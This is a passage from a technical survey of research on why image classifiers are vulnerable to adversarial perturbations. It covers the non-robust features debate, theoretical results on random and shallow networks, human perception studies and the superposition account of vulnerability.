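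Shamir and colleagues say that this need not contradict the features account, and under the formal definition it doesn't. Height above the old network's boundary is positive for cats and negative for guacamole, and a small perturbation reverses its sign, so it is a useful, non-robust feature. But the original pictures all lie on the manifold, and they are above or below the boundary only because training bent the boundary around them. On this account, training a network creates the fragile feature, whereas Ilyas and colleagues think it was already in the photographs. Under both accounts, a new network should be able to learn from the perturbations, so the wrong-label experiment cannot decide between them.

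### Perturbations as sums of training images

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that learning from perturbations works in a simple network. Gradient descent changes the first-layer weights by multiples of the training inputs, so a trained network's gradient contains traces of those inputs. Kumano and colleagues considered two classes, a network with one hidden layer, and N training images x₁ to x_N that are nearly at right angles to one another. After long training, such a network labels an input z by the sign of

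S(z) = λ₁y₁(x₁·z) + … + λ_N y_N(x_N·z),

where the λs are positive. The most damaging perturbation towards a target label t then points along

t·(λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N),

which adds up the training images of the target class and subtracts those of the other. It may look like noise, but it contains information about the whole training set.

If a new network trains on the perturbed images, its score is the sum of two parts: a contribution from the original images with their wrong labels, and a positive multiple of the old network's score S(z). When the target labels are random, the contributions to the first part mostly cancel. For a test image weakly related to many training images, the first part shrinks at least as fast as 1/N and the second only as fast as 1/√N, so with enough images the new network agrees with the old one. The main exceptions are test images that closely resemble a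 few training images.

Kumano and colleagues repeated the wrong-label experiment on three datasets and also added perturbations to images of pure noise. The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images.

| Data | Random targets, L2 | Fixed targets, L2 | Fixed targets, L∞ | Perturbed noise, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.9% | 38.4% | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.8% | 25.1% | 22.9% | 30.2% |
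| CIFAR-10 | 77.1% | 42.8% | 51.5% | 10.2% |

The CIFAR-10 results with fixed targets agree with those of Ilyas and colleagues, but the effect is less consistent in other settings. Accuracy was no better than guessing on MNIST with fixed targets and an L∞ budget, or on CIFAR-10 with perturbed noise. When perturbations were confined to a few pixels, a network learned to classify 54.9% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly with random targets, but only 16.8% with fixed ones.

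The theory also assumes that training examples are nearly at right angles to one another, which photographs are not. Its proof allows only perturbations whose size shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, this reduces the permitted size by a factor of more than 200.

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed both restrictions but assumed a very wide network. In such a network, each weight moves so little during training that the hidden units hardly ever switch on or off for a given input. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, with more weight on those similar to the image under attack, plus a small remainder. The new network provably agrees with the old one on any input far enough from both decision boundaries, provided the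 main terms of their scores have the same sign. The required width grows with the square of the input dimension. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million, before other factors, though in simulations with 100 dimensions a width of about 100 was enough.

These theorems support Wallace's reading at least as much as that of Ilyas and colleagues, because they prove that the new network copies the old one whether or not the old one is right. In one simulation, the "images" were random noise with random labels, so no pattern could predict the label of a new one, and the old network had memorised them. A new network trained only on other noise images, perturbed with the old network's help, still gave 99% of the memorised images their arbitrary labels. What Kumano and colleagues call class features can therefore be traces of particular training images rather than patterns that hold for the class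 in general. Their networks are also shallow, so the theory covers only sums of raw images, not the more abstract features that a deep network may use.

### Human responses to adversarial perturbations

If a perturbation carries real information about its target class, people might respond to it slightly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). They gave ten ImageNet networks an extra layer that blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. The perturbations changed colour values by 32 of the 256 levels, which is easy to notice but does not hide the object.

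Elsayed and colleagues showed each picture to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering masks, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. In a control condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, so that it degraded the picture about as much but no longer matched it. In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a picture of an aeroplane might be perturbed towards "dog" to test whether people would choose "dog" over "cat".

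Elsayed and colleagues found that the perturbations influenced people's choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report results for the same design, also with 38 people. The error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with upside-down perturbations. They warn that such large perturbations may simply have covered important parts of the animal. People with unlimited time to tell cats from dogs still made more errors with the adversarial version, 13.5% against 8.9%.

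Veerabadran and colleagues therefore ran three further experiments with smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 levels, and no time limit. Each of nearly 1,200 people saw two versions of the same picture side by side and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In one experiment neither version showed the class in question, and the two perturbations targeted different wrong classes. Any consistent preference in that experiment had to come from the perturbations, because the picture itself gave no reason to choose either version. People's choices matched those of networks more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and by 5 to 7 in the other two. The, preference grew with the size of the perturbation.

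This is good evidence that some perturbations carry information about their target class that is not specific to one network. It is less clear that this information consists of non-robust features as Ilyas and colleagues define them. A faint trace of ordinary cat-like shape would have the same effect on people, and Goh showed that perturbations can contain such traces. Veerabadran and colleagues found that networks that rely more on shape agreed better with people, which gives some support to this explanation.

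Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, found that averaging perturbations from many networks often reveals a recognisable outline, although a single network's perturbation looks like noise. For each of 200 ImageNet pictures, they computed perturbations with 270 networks, using ten slightly noisy copies of the picture for each network, and averaged all 2,700. People who saw only the averaged perturbation chose the right class from 20 options 80.7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

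These attacks did not target any particular class. The outline usually showed the original object with light and dark reversed, so adding it to the picture lowers the object's contrast. In attacks that did target a class, Menn and colleagues mostly saw features of that class appear.

The averaged perturbations were also more effective. With every colour value changed by 0.02 of its range, perturbations from a single network reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, while averaged ones reduced it to 13.2%. Applied alone, the part of the perturbation inside the object's outline reduced accuracy to between 32% and 37%, while the background part reduced it to between 61% and 69%.

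Averaging keeps what the networks have in common and cancels what is specific to each, so these results are better evidence about transfer than about why a single network fails. When Menn and colleagues had another network classify single-network perturbations, its accuracy was no better than chance. The shared part also seems to be a faint version of features that people use, rather than an invisible pattern of a different kind.

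Studies disagree about how well people can predict the labels machines give to more conspicuous adversarial images, including television-like static and synthetic shapes. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often do so. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found only weak agreement between people and machines, and it varied greatly across people and images. They attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, and it fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options.

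## The case that adversarial examples reflect the trained model

The wrong-label experiments of Ilyas and colleagues showed that a network can learn from adversarial perturbations how to classify real photographs. The experiments did not show whether every perturbation contains information useful for classification, or whether that information comes from the photographs or from the way networks process them.

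### Perturbations that fool a single network

Nakkiran suspected that ordinary attacks pick up features of the target class along the way. Planes usually appear against a blue sky, so an attack that turns a dog into a "plane" may simply make the picture bluer. To prevent this, he trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, then trained ten more from different random initial weights. His attack minimises

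L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the attacked network, t is the wrong label, y is the correct one, and f₁ to f₁₀ are the other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong label, while the second penalises any change that makes the other ten less sure of the correct one.

Nakkiran tested the results on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack. He also repeated the fixed-target version of the wrong-label experiment, in which every altered dog picture is labeled "frog". The last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the altered pictures, measured first against the true test labels and then against labels shifted by one class, as in its training set.

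| Budget | Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Retrained: true labels | Retrained: shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 8/255 | PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2, 2.5 | PGD | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The retrained networks scored below the 10% expected from guessing because they learned the visible pattern instead.

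All these networks had the same design and the same training photographs, so the weakness that Nakkiran's attack exploits must come from chance details of one training run. However, his second term also rewards changes that make the other networks more confident in the correct label. The perturbation on a dog may therefore add faint dog patterns, which could keep a retrained network from detecting some frog patterns. Even so, a perturbation that fails on eleven similar networks is very unlikely to work on the twelfth because of patterns they all share.

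In reply, Engstrom and colleagues distinguished two possible worlds. In one, adversarial examples exploit directions to which a network is sensitive but which don't help it classify new photographs, so making the network robust means removing defects such as overfitting. In the other, adversarial examples reverse features that do help to classify photographs. Engstrom and colleagues had claimed only that adversarial examples of the second kind exist, not that all of them are of that kind or that the dataset is the only cause. Nakkiran also thinks that both kinds exist, and that the search method determines which kind one finds. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much each contributes.

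### How common each kind is

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the proportions. For each network they attacked, they trained four more with the same design but different initial weights, and recorded how much a perturbation changed the four networks' average output. They divided this by the typical difference between natural pictures of the two classes. A value of 1 means the other networks respond as if the object had changed, and a value near 0 means they hardly respond. Crawford and colleagues call adversarial examples with very low values "adversarial bugs".

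The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a value below 0.05. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
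| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

For ordinary networks, the table shows that bugs are common among the smallest perturbations PGD finds and almost absent among those it finds at the usual budget of 8/255. This reflects how PGD searches more than how many bugs exist, since Nakkiran's attack found one for nearly every picture at 8/255. PGD keeps moving towards the target class after crossing the decision boundary, and Szegedy and colleagues had already found that longer perturbations in the same direction transfer much better.

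Other results suggest that the two kinds have different mechanisms. Crawford and colleagues altered adversarial pictures with the same small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while those made by Nakkiran's method kept it 3.9% of the time and went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. SAM removed most of the bugs, but the average L2 perturbation needed to move the shared features stayed at 0.38, the same as for ordinary training. Adversarial training raised it to 1.61.

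The measure relies on Crawford and colleagues' assumption that a perturbation uses features of the data if it affects other networks with the same design. But networks with the same design and training method may also share a defect, and the perturbation could affect them through that defect instead.

### Black and white squares

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset that he argues contains no fragile predictive patterns. Each picture is the size of a CIFAR-10 image and is either all white (every value is 1) or all black (every value is −1), with random noise of up to 0.1 added to each value. One label in ten is wrong. A classifier that adds up the values identifies the colour perfectly, and it withstands any perturbation below 0.9 per value because no such perturbation can change a value's sign.

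He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 per value could then change its classification of almost every test picture. The network had been robust after a single pass through the data.

A rough linear calculation shows how memorising wrong labels can make a network vulnerable to small changes. To give a mislabelled white picture its "black" label, the network has to recognise that picture's particular noise. If it does this by adding the noise patterns of all roughly 1,000 mislabelled pictures to its weights, with the appropriate signs, each memorised picture's own pattern contributes about 10 units to its score, which must outweigh the evidence from its colour. But an attacker who changes every value by 0.01 in the direction of the summed patterns moves the score by about 45 units, which is enough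 to outweigh the evidence from any picture's colour. A ResNet is not linear, but the same small changes can add up in it.

*Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018) argues more generally that any method that fits its training data perfectly must have abundant adversarial examples if some labels are wrong. With enough data, almost every input is close to a mislabelled example, and the classifier repeats the mistake there. Image datasets can't be made large enough for this, though. Two white squares typically differ by an L2 distance of about 4.5, eight times the length of Nakkiran's perturbation. The network must therefore also extend what it memorised to inputs far from the mislabelled pictures. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a guarantee of this kind for all bounded input distributions, and shows that a learner's bias towards certain types of function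 can make the harm much worse. Its experiments also suggest that the labelling mistakes people make do less harm than random ones.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) found wrong labels in both MNIST and CIFAR-10 and identified memorising them as one source of vulnerability. It also attributed vulnerability to a bias in the decision boundaries that gradient descent produces, so correcting the labels would not remove all of the vulnerability.

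Engstrom and colleagues saw the squares as support for their view that the dataset matters, because ordinary training produces a robust network when there are no wrong labels and no overfitting. The dataset does matter here, but in a different way from the one their paper describes. The wrong labels are part of the dataset, but the noise patterns the network memorised do not help it predict the colour of a new square.

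### An objection to the definition

Nakkiran argues that Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a useful, non-robust feature is empty because every dataset has such features. He points out that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data.

For the squares, the average pixel value is a robust feature. Suppose a second function equals this average if every value is within 0.1 of pure black or pure white, and equals minus the average otherwise. The two agree on every picture that the dataset can produce, so they predict the colour equally well. But at least one of a picture's 3,072 values is almost certain to be within 0.001 of the 0.1 limit, so a change of 0.001 is enough to reverse the second function's sign. The second function therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although it describes nothing about the squares that the average does not.

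Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this objection directly, but they did reply to a related example from Goh, which mixes a robust feature with fragile noise. They accepted that their framework allows such cases and called a more precise framework an important goal. They had designed theirs to describe and predict their experiments, and they argued that the experiments establish more than the definition does. If networks relied on mixtures like Goh's, an attack would reverse only the useless noise. A network trained on the altered pictures would then learn the robust part with the wrong label and fail on real photographs, but the actual networks succeeded on them.

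This is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't fix the definition. We could fix it by counting only functions that a network would learn in practice. Whether a dataset has non-robust features would then depend on the network and its training as well as on the data.

### The same features under other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested how far non-robust features depend on the training method. They argued that a truly useful feature should help under several methods, and compared ordinary supervised training, which uses labels throughout, with three methods that learn from pictures alone:

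- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to two altered copies of the same picture.
- Masked-image modelling trains it to fill in hidden parts of a picture.
- Diffusion models learn to remove noise.

After each kind of training, a simple linear classifier learned to predict the labels from the network's internal representation.

The training pictures came from the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robustified dataset and its control. The procedure produces "robust" pictures, which visibly resemble the class on their label, when it uses an adversarially trained network. When it uses an ordinary network, the pictures are "non-robust" and still look to a person like the random starting picture. The table shows each method's accuracy on real test photographs as a percentage of the accuracy it reaches when trained on real photographs.

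| Training pictures | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 88.0% | 79.1% | 89.6% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 91.4% | 43.3% | 30.7% | 51.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, robust | 88.0% | 77.5% | 69.1% | 86.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet, non-robust | 64.5% | 7.4% | 13.4% | 14.1% |

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. They compare these features to a backdoor, a meaningless pattern that an attacker adds to training pictures so that a network associates it with a label. But a backdoor predicts labels only where somebody has inserted it. A supervised network trained on the non-robust pictures classified unaltered photographs almost as well as one trained on real pictures, so whatever it learned must predict labels in those photographs too.

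The low scores also have a more ordinary explanation. The non-robust pattern is faint, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, and the visible content of the picture is unrelated to its label. Learning to fill in missing patches does not require a network to preserve a faint pattern that is distinctive only because it matches a label the network is never given. Once the network discards the pattern, the linear classifier cannot recover it. A real but equally faint signal might score just as badly, and Li and colleagues did not include one as a control.

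Another of their experiments is harder to explain in this way. They made non-robust pictures with networks trained by the other three methods, starting from noise. Pictures made with a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy under contrastive learning but only 18.7% under supervised training. A supervised network is trained on the labels and should be able to use any pattern that predicts them, however faint, so its near-failure suggests that these features are specific to a training method. The results for the other methods were weaker. Pictures made with a masked-image network gave 22.2% under their own method and 21.7% under contrastive learning.

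Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. But the separation between training methods is only partial. An attack on the contrastive objective reduced a network's classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When Li and colleagues simplified the objective to the distance between the representations of the original and altered pictures, the attack reduced accuracy to 33.2%.

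The evidence is therefore consistent with networks using features that predict the labels of new photographs but depend heavily on how each network learned.

### What the robustified pictures can teach

Li and colleagues also returned to the experiment in which ordinary training on robustified pictures produced a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had measured 21.85% accuracy against PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. Li and colleagues got 18.93% against the stronger AutoAttack, so the original result largely holds up, though an earlier version of their paper had reported only 3.65%. The outcome depends strongly on data augmentation, which randomly alters pictures during training. Accuracy under attack was 8.24% without augmentation and 20.76% with random flips, crops and colour changes.

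Contrastive, masked-image and diffusion training on robustified pictures left accuracy below 3% against attacks with an L∞ budget of 4/255. Masked-image and diffusion training on ordinary photographs gave about the same accuracy. Li and colleagues infer that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability and that a defence must also act on the model.

Crawford and colleagues interpret the remaining weakness differently. Their network trained on robustified pictures had 2.0% robust accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. If bugs caused the gap, most successful attacks should have failed on other networks, but only 6.4% failed by the measure in the table above. They then used this network to make a second generation of robustified pictures, which looked like those made with an ordinary network. They conclude that the network had learned new non-robust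 features from pictures meant to contain only robust ones, since a dataset alone does not determine which features a network will use.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, yet a small change to its input can reverse its output. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, explain why with a network that has one hidden layer of m units:

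f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x).

Here σ is the activation function, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. The input has d values of size around 1, so its length is about √d. The entries of each wᵢ are random with variance 1/d, and each aᵢ is random with variance 1/m.

Each product wᵢ·x is then around 1, and so is the output, because the m terms have random signs and mostly cancel. The gradient of f also has a length around 1. If the function is nearly linear along the gradient, a step of length

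|f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖

brings the output to zero, and a slightly longer one reverses its sign. For rectified linear units, a step of length 2 would be enough for about 95% of random networks, if they were exactly linear. For an input with 3,072 values, that is under 4% of its length. The ratio shrinks as 1/√d as the dimension grows.

The difficult part is proving that the gradient does not shrink or change direction before the output changes sign. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved this for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) extended the result to many more combinations of widths, and Montanari and Wu removed the limit on width altogether. In all these networks, each unit has a separate weight for every value in the previous layer.

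Image classifiers are usually convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks also have nearby inputs with the opposite output, but it guaranteed them only at a larger distance and gave no way to find them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, February 2026) reduced this distance to about 1/√d of the input's length, which is essentially the smallest possible. It also proved that a single gradient step reverses the output with at least 95% probability.

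A simplified version of their proof follows the gradient continuously and needs three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

1. The output at the starting point is at most some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least some constant C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient therefore keeps a length of at least 2C/3 along the path. Over a path of length 2a/C, the output changes by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign reverses. To prove the third fact, Daniely and Mehalel had to bound how much a random convolutional layer can magnify its input. They split the input into frequencies, which a convolution treats independently, and bounded the magnification of each one. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow too much from one layer to the next, and a smooth activation function.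 The last assumption excludes the standard rectified linear unit, although the researchers expect the result to hold for it too.

These theorems use what Diochnos and colleagues call the prediction-change definition, which counts any change in output, whether or not it causes an error. A random network's answers are unrelated to the true labels, so reversing the output's sign can correct a wrong answer as easily as it can spoil a right one. The theorems show that networks are fragile before training, but they do not show that training preserves this fragility.

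Random networks matter to this dispute because their adversarial examples cannot be caused by a pattern in the data. Daniely and Schacham's result holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these the interesting cases, since people recognise pictures robustly. They also trained networks of two to eight layers to separate even from odd digits, with every input rescaled to a length of 28. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most digits, much as the theory for random networks would predict. This agreement suggests that trained networks may have adversarial examples for the same reason, but useful non-robust features could also put the decision boundary that close to the digits.

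### Robust solutions that training misses

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units. It proves that, for some datasets, gradient descent in the limit of very small steps is biased towards a network that misclassifies slightly altered versions of its own training examples, even though a robust network of the same kind exists.

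*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) studies networks trained on data that forms separate clusters. These networks classify new points well but are not robust, even though robust networks exist for the same data. The harmful perturbation depends only on the distribution of the data, so the same one works for different inputs and different trained networks. Adversarial examples transfer here because the same training method produces the same avoidable flaw. This weakens an important argument for the features account, in which transfer is usually taken as a sign that networks have found the same useful pattern.

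*Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) shows that a different activation function can prevent this mistake. Training on data with many subclasses gives a fragile network when it uses rectified linear units, but favours a robust one when it uses a polynomial version of the same unit. The experiment with robustified pictures changed the data instead and kept the training method. If either change can help, it makes little sense to attribute the fragility entirely to the data or entirely to the model. However, the theorem concerns small networks and artificial clusters, and nobody has made photograph classifiers robust just by replacing their activation function.

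### Patterns that data and model produce together

In 2020 the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggested that some non-robust features are artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. Such patterns are neither inherent in the data nor random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. The horn itself has not changed, but the drop is not noise, and someone who understands the Doppler effect can use it to work out the train's speed.

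Buckner gives another example from signal processing. Engineers often approximate a signal by a sum of smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, however many waves they add. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is, but the sum gives the wrong value for the signal there. A non-robust feature could likewise predict the labels of photographs and still mislead anyone who took it for a property of the objects in them.

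The three possibilities have different testable consequences. Noise that one network has memorised should not help a different network classify new photographs, and Nakkiran's perturbations fit this description. A pattern inherent in the data should be useful to many kinds of learner. An artefact should be predictive and reproducible, but only for networks that process pictures in a certain way, and it should disappear when that processing changes. Buckner therefore recommends training networks with many different designs and settings on the same data, and trusting a feature more if it keeps appearing. The features that PGD exploits do well on this test across supervised networks of different designs, but badly across the training methods that Li and colleagues compared.

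Mistakes on unaltered photographs also seem to depend on both the data and the trained model. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines ImageNet test photographs that an ordinary network gets wrong and an adversarially trained one gets right. For one pair of ResNet-50 networks, there were 2,140 such photographs among 50,000. Removing fine detail from them corrected the ordinary network's answer in 31.8% of cases. But transferring that detail to other photographs produced the same wrong answer only 0.17% of the time, so the detail misleads the network only in combination with the rest of the picture.

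The share of such photographs stayed between about 3% and 5% across 17 robust networks of several designs, but the networks differed in which photographs these were. Between designs, the overlap (photographs in both sets divided by photographs in either) was usually below 0.15. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.02, so membership in the set depends on the photograph as well as the network. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 photographs from the set of 2,140 and added 873 others.

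Zhang and colleagues attribute these mistakes to non-robust features, but that explanation is less certain. Any two imperfect networks disagree on some photographs. The researchers also selected photographs that the ordinary network gets wrong, so its accuracy on them starts at zero and can only rise when they are altered. Comparing two ordinary networks would show how much of the effect is related to robustness.

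Even a clear failure of Buckner's test would not prove that a feature is an artefact. Some animals have four types of colour receptor and see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people cannot. Buckner accepts that the line between artefacts and real features is hard to draw and may depend on the purpose, and gives more weight to explaining where a pattern comes from. Early image generators left faint checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Once researchers had traced these to the way the networks enlarged an image, they could predict when the patterns would appear and reduce or remove them. They would need a similar account of which designs and settings produce which non-robust features.

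## How crowded internal representations can produce adversarial examples

Buckner wanted an account of which network designs and settings produce which non-robust features. One candidate comes from mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a network's internal values to work out what it computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that a small network can store more features than it has dimensions. Features stored this way interfere with one another, and an attacker can exploit the interference.

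In this section, a "feature" is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as a floppy ear or a left-facing curve. This definition is narrower than that of Ilyas and colleagues, who count any function of the input. A layer with 512 units turns each picture into a point in a 512-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in that space, and that a picture with more of the feature lies further along that direction.

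### Superposition and interference

Suppose that feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The layer's values are then h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, and a later layer can read feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ·h = aⱼ + (sum over all other features i of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ)).

The first term is the correct reading, and the second is interference, which disappears only if every other active feature is perpendicular to vⱼ. A layer with m units has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions. If it stores more than m features, which is called superposition, some of their directions must overlap.

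The smallest example stores two features in one unit, the first as a positive value and the second as a negative one. Elhage and colleagues call such features an antipodal pair. If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.5, the unit holds 0.5. The network reads the first feature as 0.5 and the second as −0.5, which a rectified linear unit replaces with zero, so both readings are right. If both features are present, with strengths 0.5 and 0.3, the unit holds 0.2 and both readings are wrong. But if each feature appears independently in one input out of 100, they appear together in only one out of 10,000.

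Their toy model does the same on a larger scale. In the version that later studies use, the input x is a list of 100 features, which the model compresses into 20 hidden units and then tries to recover:

h = Wx,  x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

Each column of W is one feature's direction. Every feature is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between x′ and x. When few features are zero, the model stores no more features than its 20 dimensions can hold without overlap. As zeros become more common, it stores more features, which interfere with each other.

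If all 100 directions have length 1, their typical overlap (the root mean square of vᵢ·vⱼ) is at least 0.2. A feature with strength 0.8 then causes a false reading of about 0.16 in another feature. A bias b of −0.2 would bring this reading below zero, and the maximum in the formula would then set it to zero. Elhage and colleagues found that without this cut-off, extra features are never worth storing.

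### The arithmetic of an attack

The bias can filter out interference on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly. Suppose that 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, and the attacker raises each one by 0.05. The target's reading moves by

100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The L2 length of this perturbation is 0.05 × √100, which is also 0.5. A perturbation of the same length applied to one of the 100 features would move the target by only 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

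The attacker could also raise the target feature directly. Under the same L2 budget, doing only that would move the reading by 0.5, and the best combination of both methods would move it by about 0.71. Interference makes this target only 1.4 times as easy to move. If the limit is instead 0.05 per feature, as in an L∞ budget, raising the target alone moves its reading by 0.05, while raising every feature moves it by 0.55, eleven times as far. Many tiny contributions add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for linear classifiers. Superposition helps explain why a network would have so many small weights that serve no purpose for the feature in question.

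These budgets apply to features, but an attacker can change only a photograph's pixels. The harm therefore also depends on how many features a small pixel change can activate.

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on a toy model, using L2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input's length. The model's vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were still hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because other convincing explanations don't involve superposition.

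### Changing one to see whether the other changes

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 of the toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, varying the sparsity to control the amount of superposition. They then attacked each model with one gradient step, again limiting the perturbation to 10% of the average input's length. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable.

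Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the test doesn't fully isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that the change in data should work against their result, since an attacker has fewer active units to exploit when most features are zero. They measure superposition as the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. In most networks, one could inflate this figure by multiplying the weights by a constant, but in the toy model the same weights store and read the features, so their size is meaningful.

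Gorton and Lewis also tested the opposite direction by training the models on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At the same sparsity, the adversarially trained models had fewer features per dimension. In the pair of models they examined closely, average interference was half as large after adversarial training. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training earlier and also reduced superposition, but they had to use attacks with 80% of the input's length to eliminate it.

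More superposition did not always mean less robustness. Vulnerability dropped sharply at the sparsity where the models began to arrange features in antipodal pairs, even though superposition was increasing. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some arrangements of overlapping features are easier to attack than others, so the amount of superposition alone does not determine vulnerability.

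### Evidence from larger networks

The amount of superposition is harder to set in a photograph classifier than in the toy model, so for ResNet18, a standard image network, Gorton and Lewis tested only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They estimated it with a sparse autoencoder, which is designed to separate overlapping features. The autoencoder learns eight times as many directions as the layer has units, then reconstructs the layer's values using only 8, 16 or 32 of those directions at a time. A layer with many overlapping features should be harder to reconstruct this way.

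The ImageNet networks had been adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 or 5. The autoencoder's error was lower for more robust networks. Gorton and Lewis say they have no hypothesis for what could lower it other than less overlap between features. But robust networks may respond to fewer aspects of a picture, so their internal values would vary along fewer directions and be easier to reconstruct, even if no features had overlapped to begin with.

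*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports a similar but smaller effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained the model further, with and without attacks on the vectors that represent its input words. The autoencoder's error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model, and 26% fewer features were active on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The variance of the internal values, which can be measured without an autoencoder, also fell faster from the main directions to the minor ones in more robust models. This supports the finding that their representations are simpler, but we would also expect it if they were easier to reconstruct for reasons other than less overlap.

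Adversarial images also activated more of the autoencoder's features than clean ones. In ResNet18's last stage, the average number of active features rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. Gorton and Lewis take the increase as a sign that attacks exploit interference. But any unusual image might activate more features, and a comparison with random noise of the same size would help rule that out.

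### Predicting the perturbation and its transfer

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classification instead of reconstruction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which first appeared in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. The true label can therefore be recalculated after any perturbation. A linear network compresses the input into m hidden dimensions and computes a score for each class.

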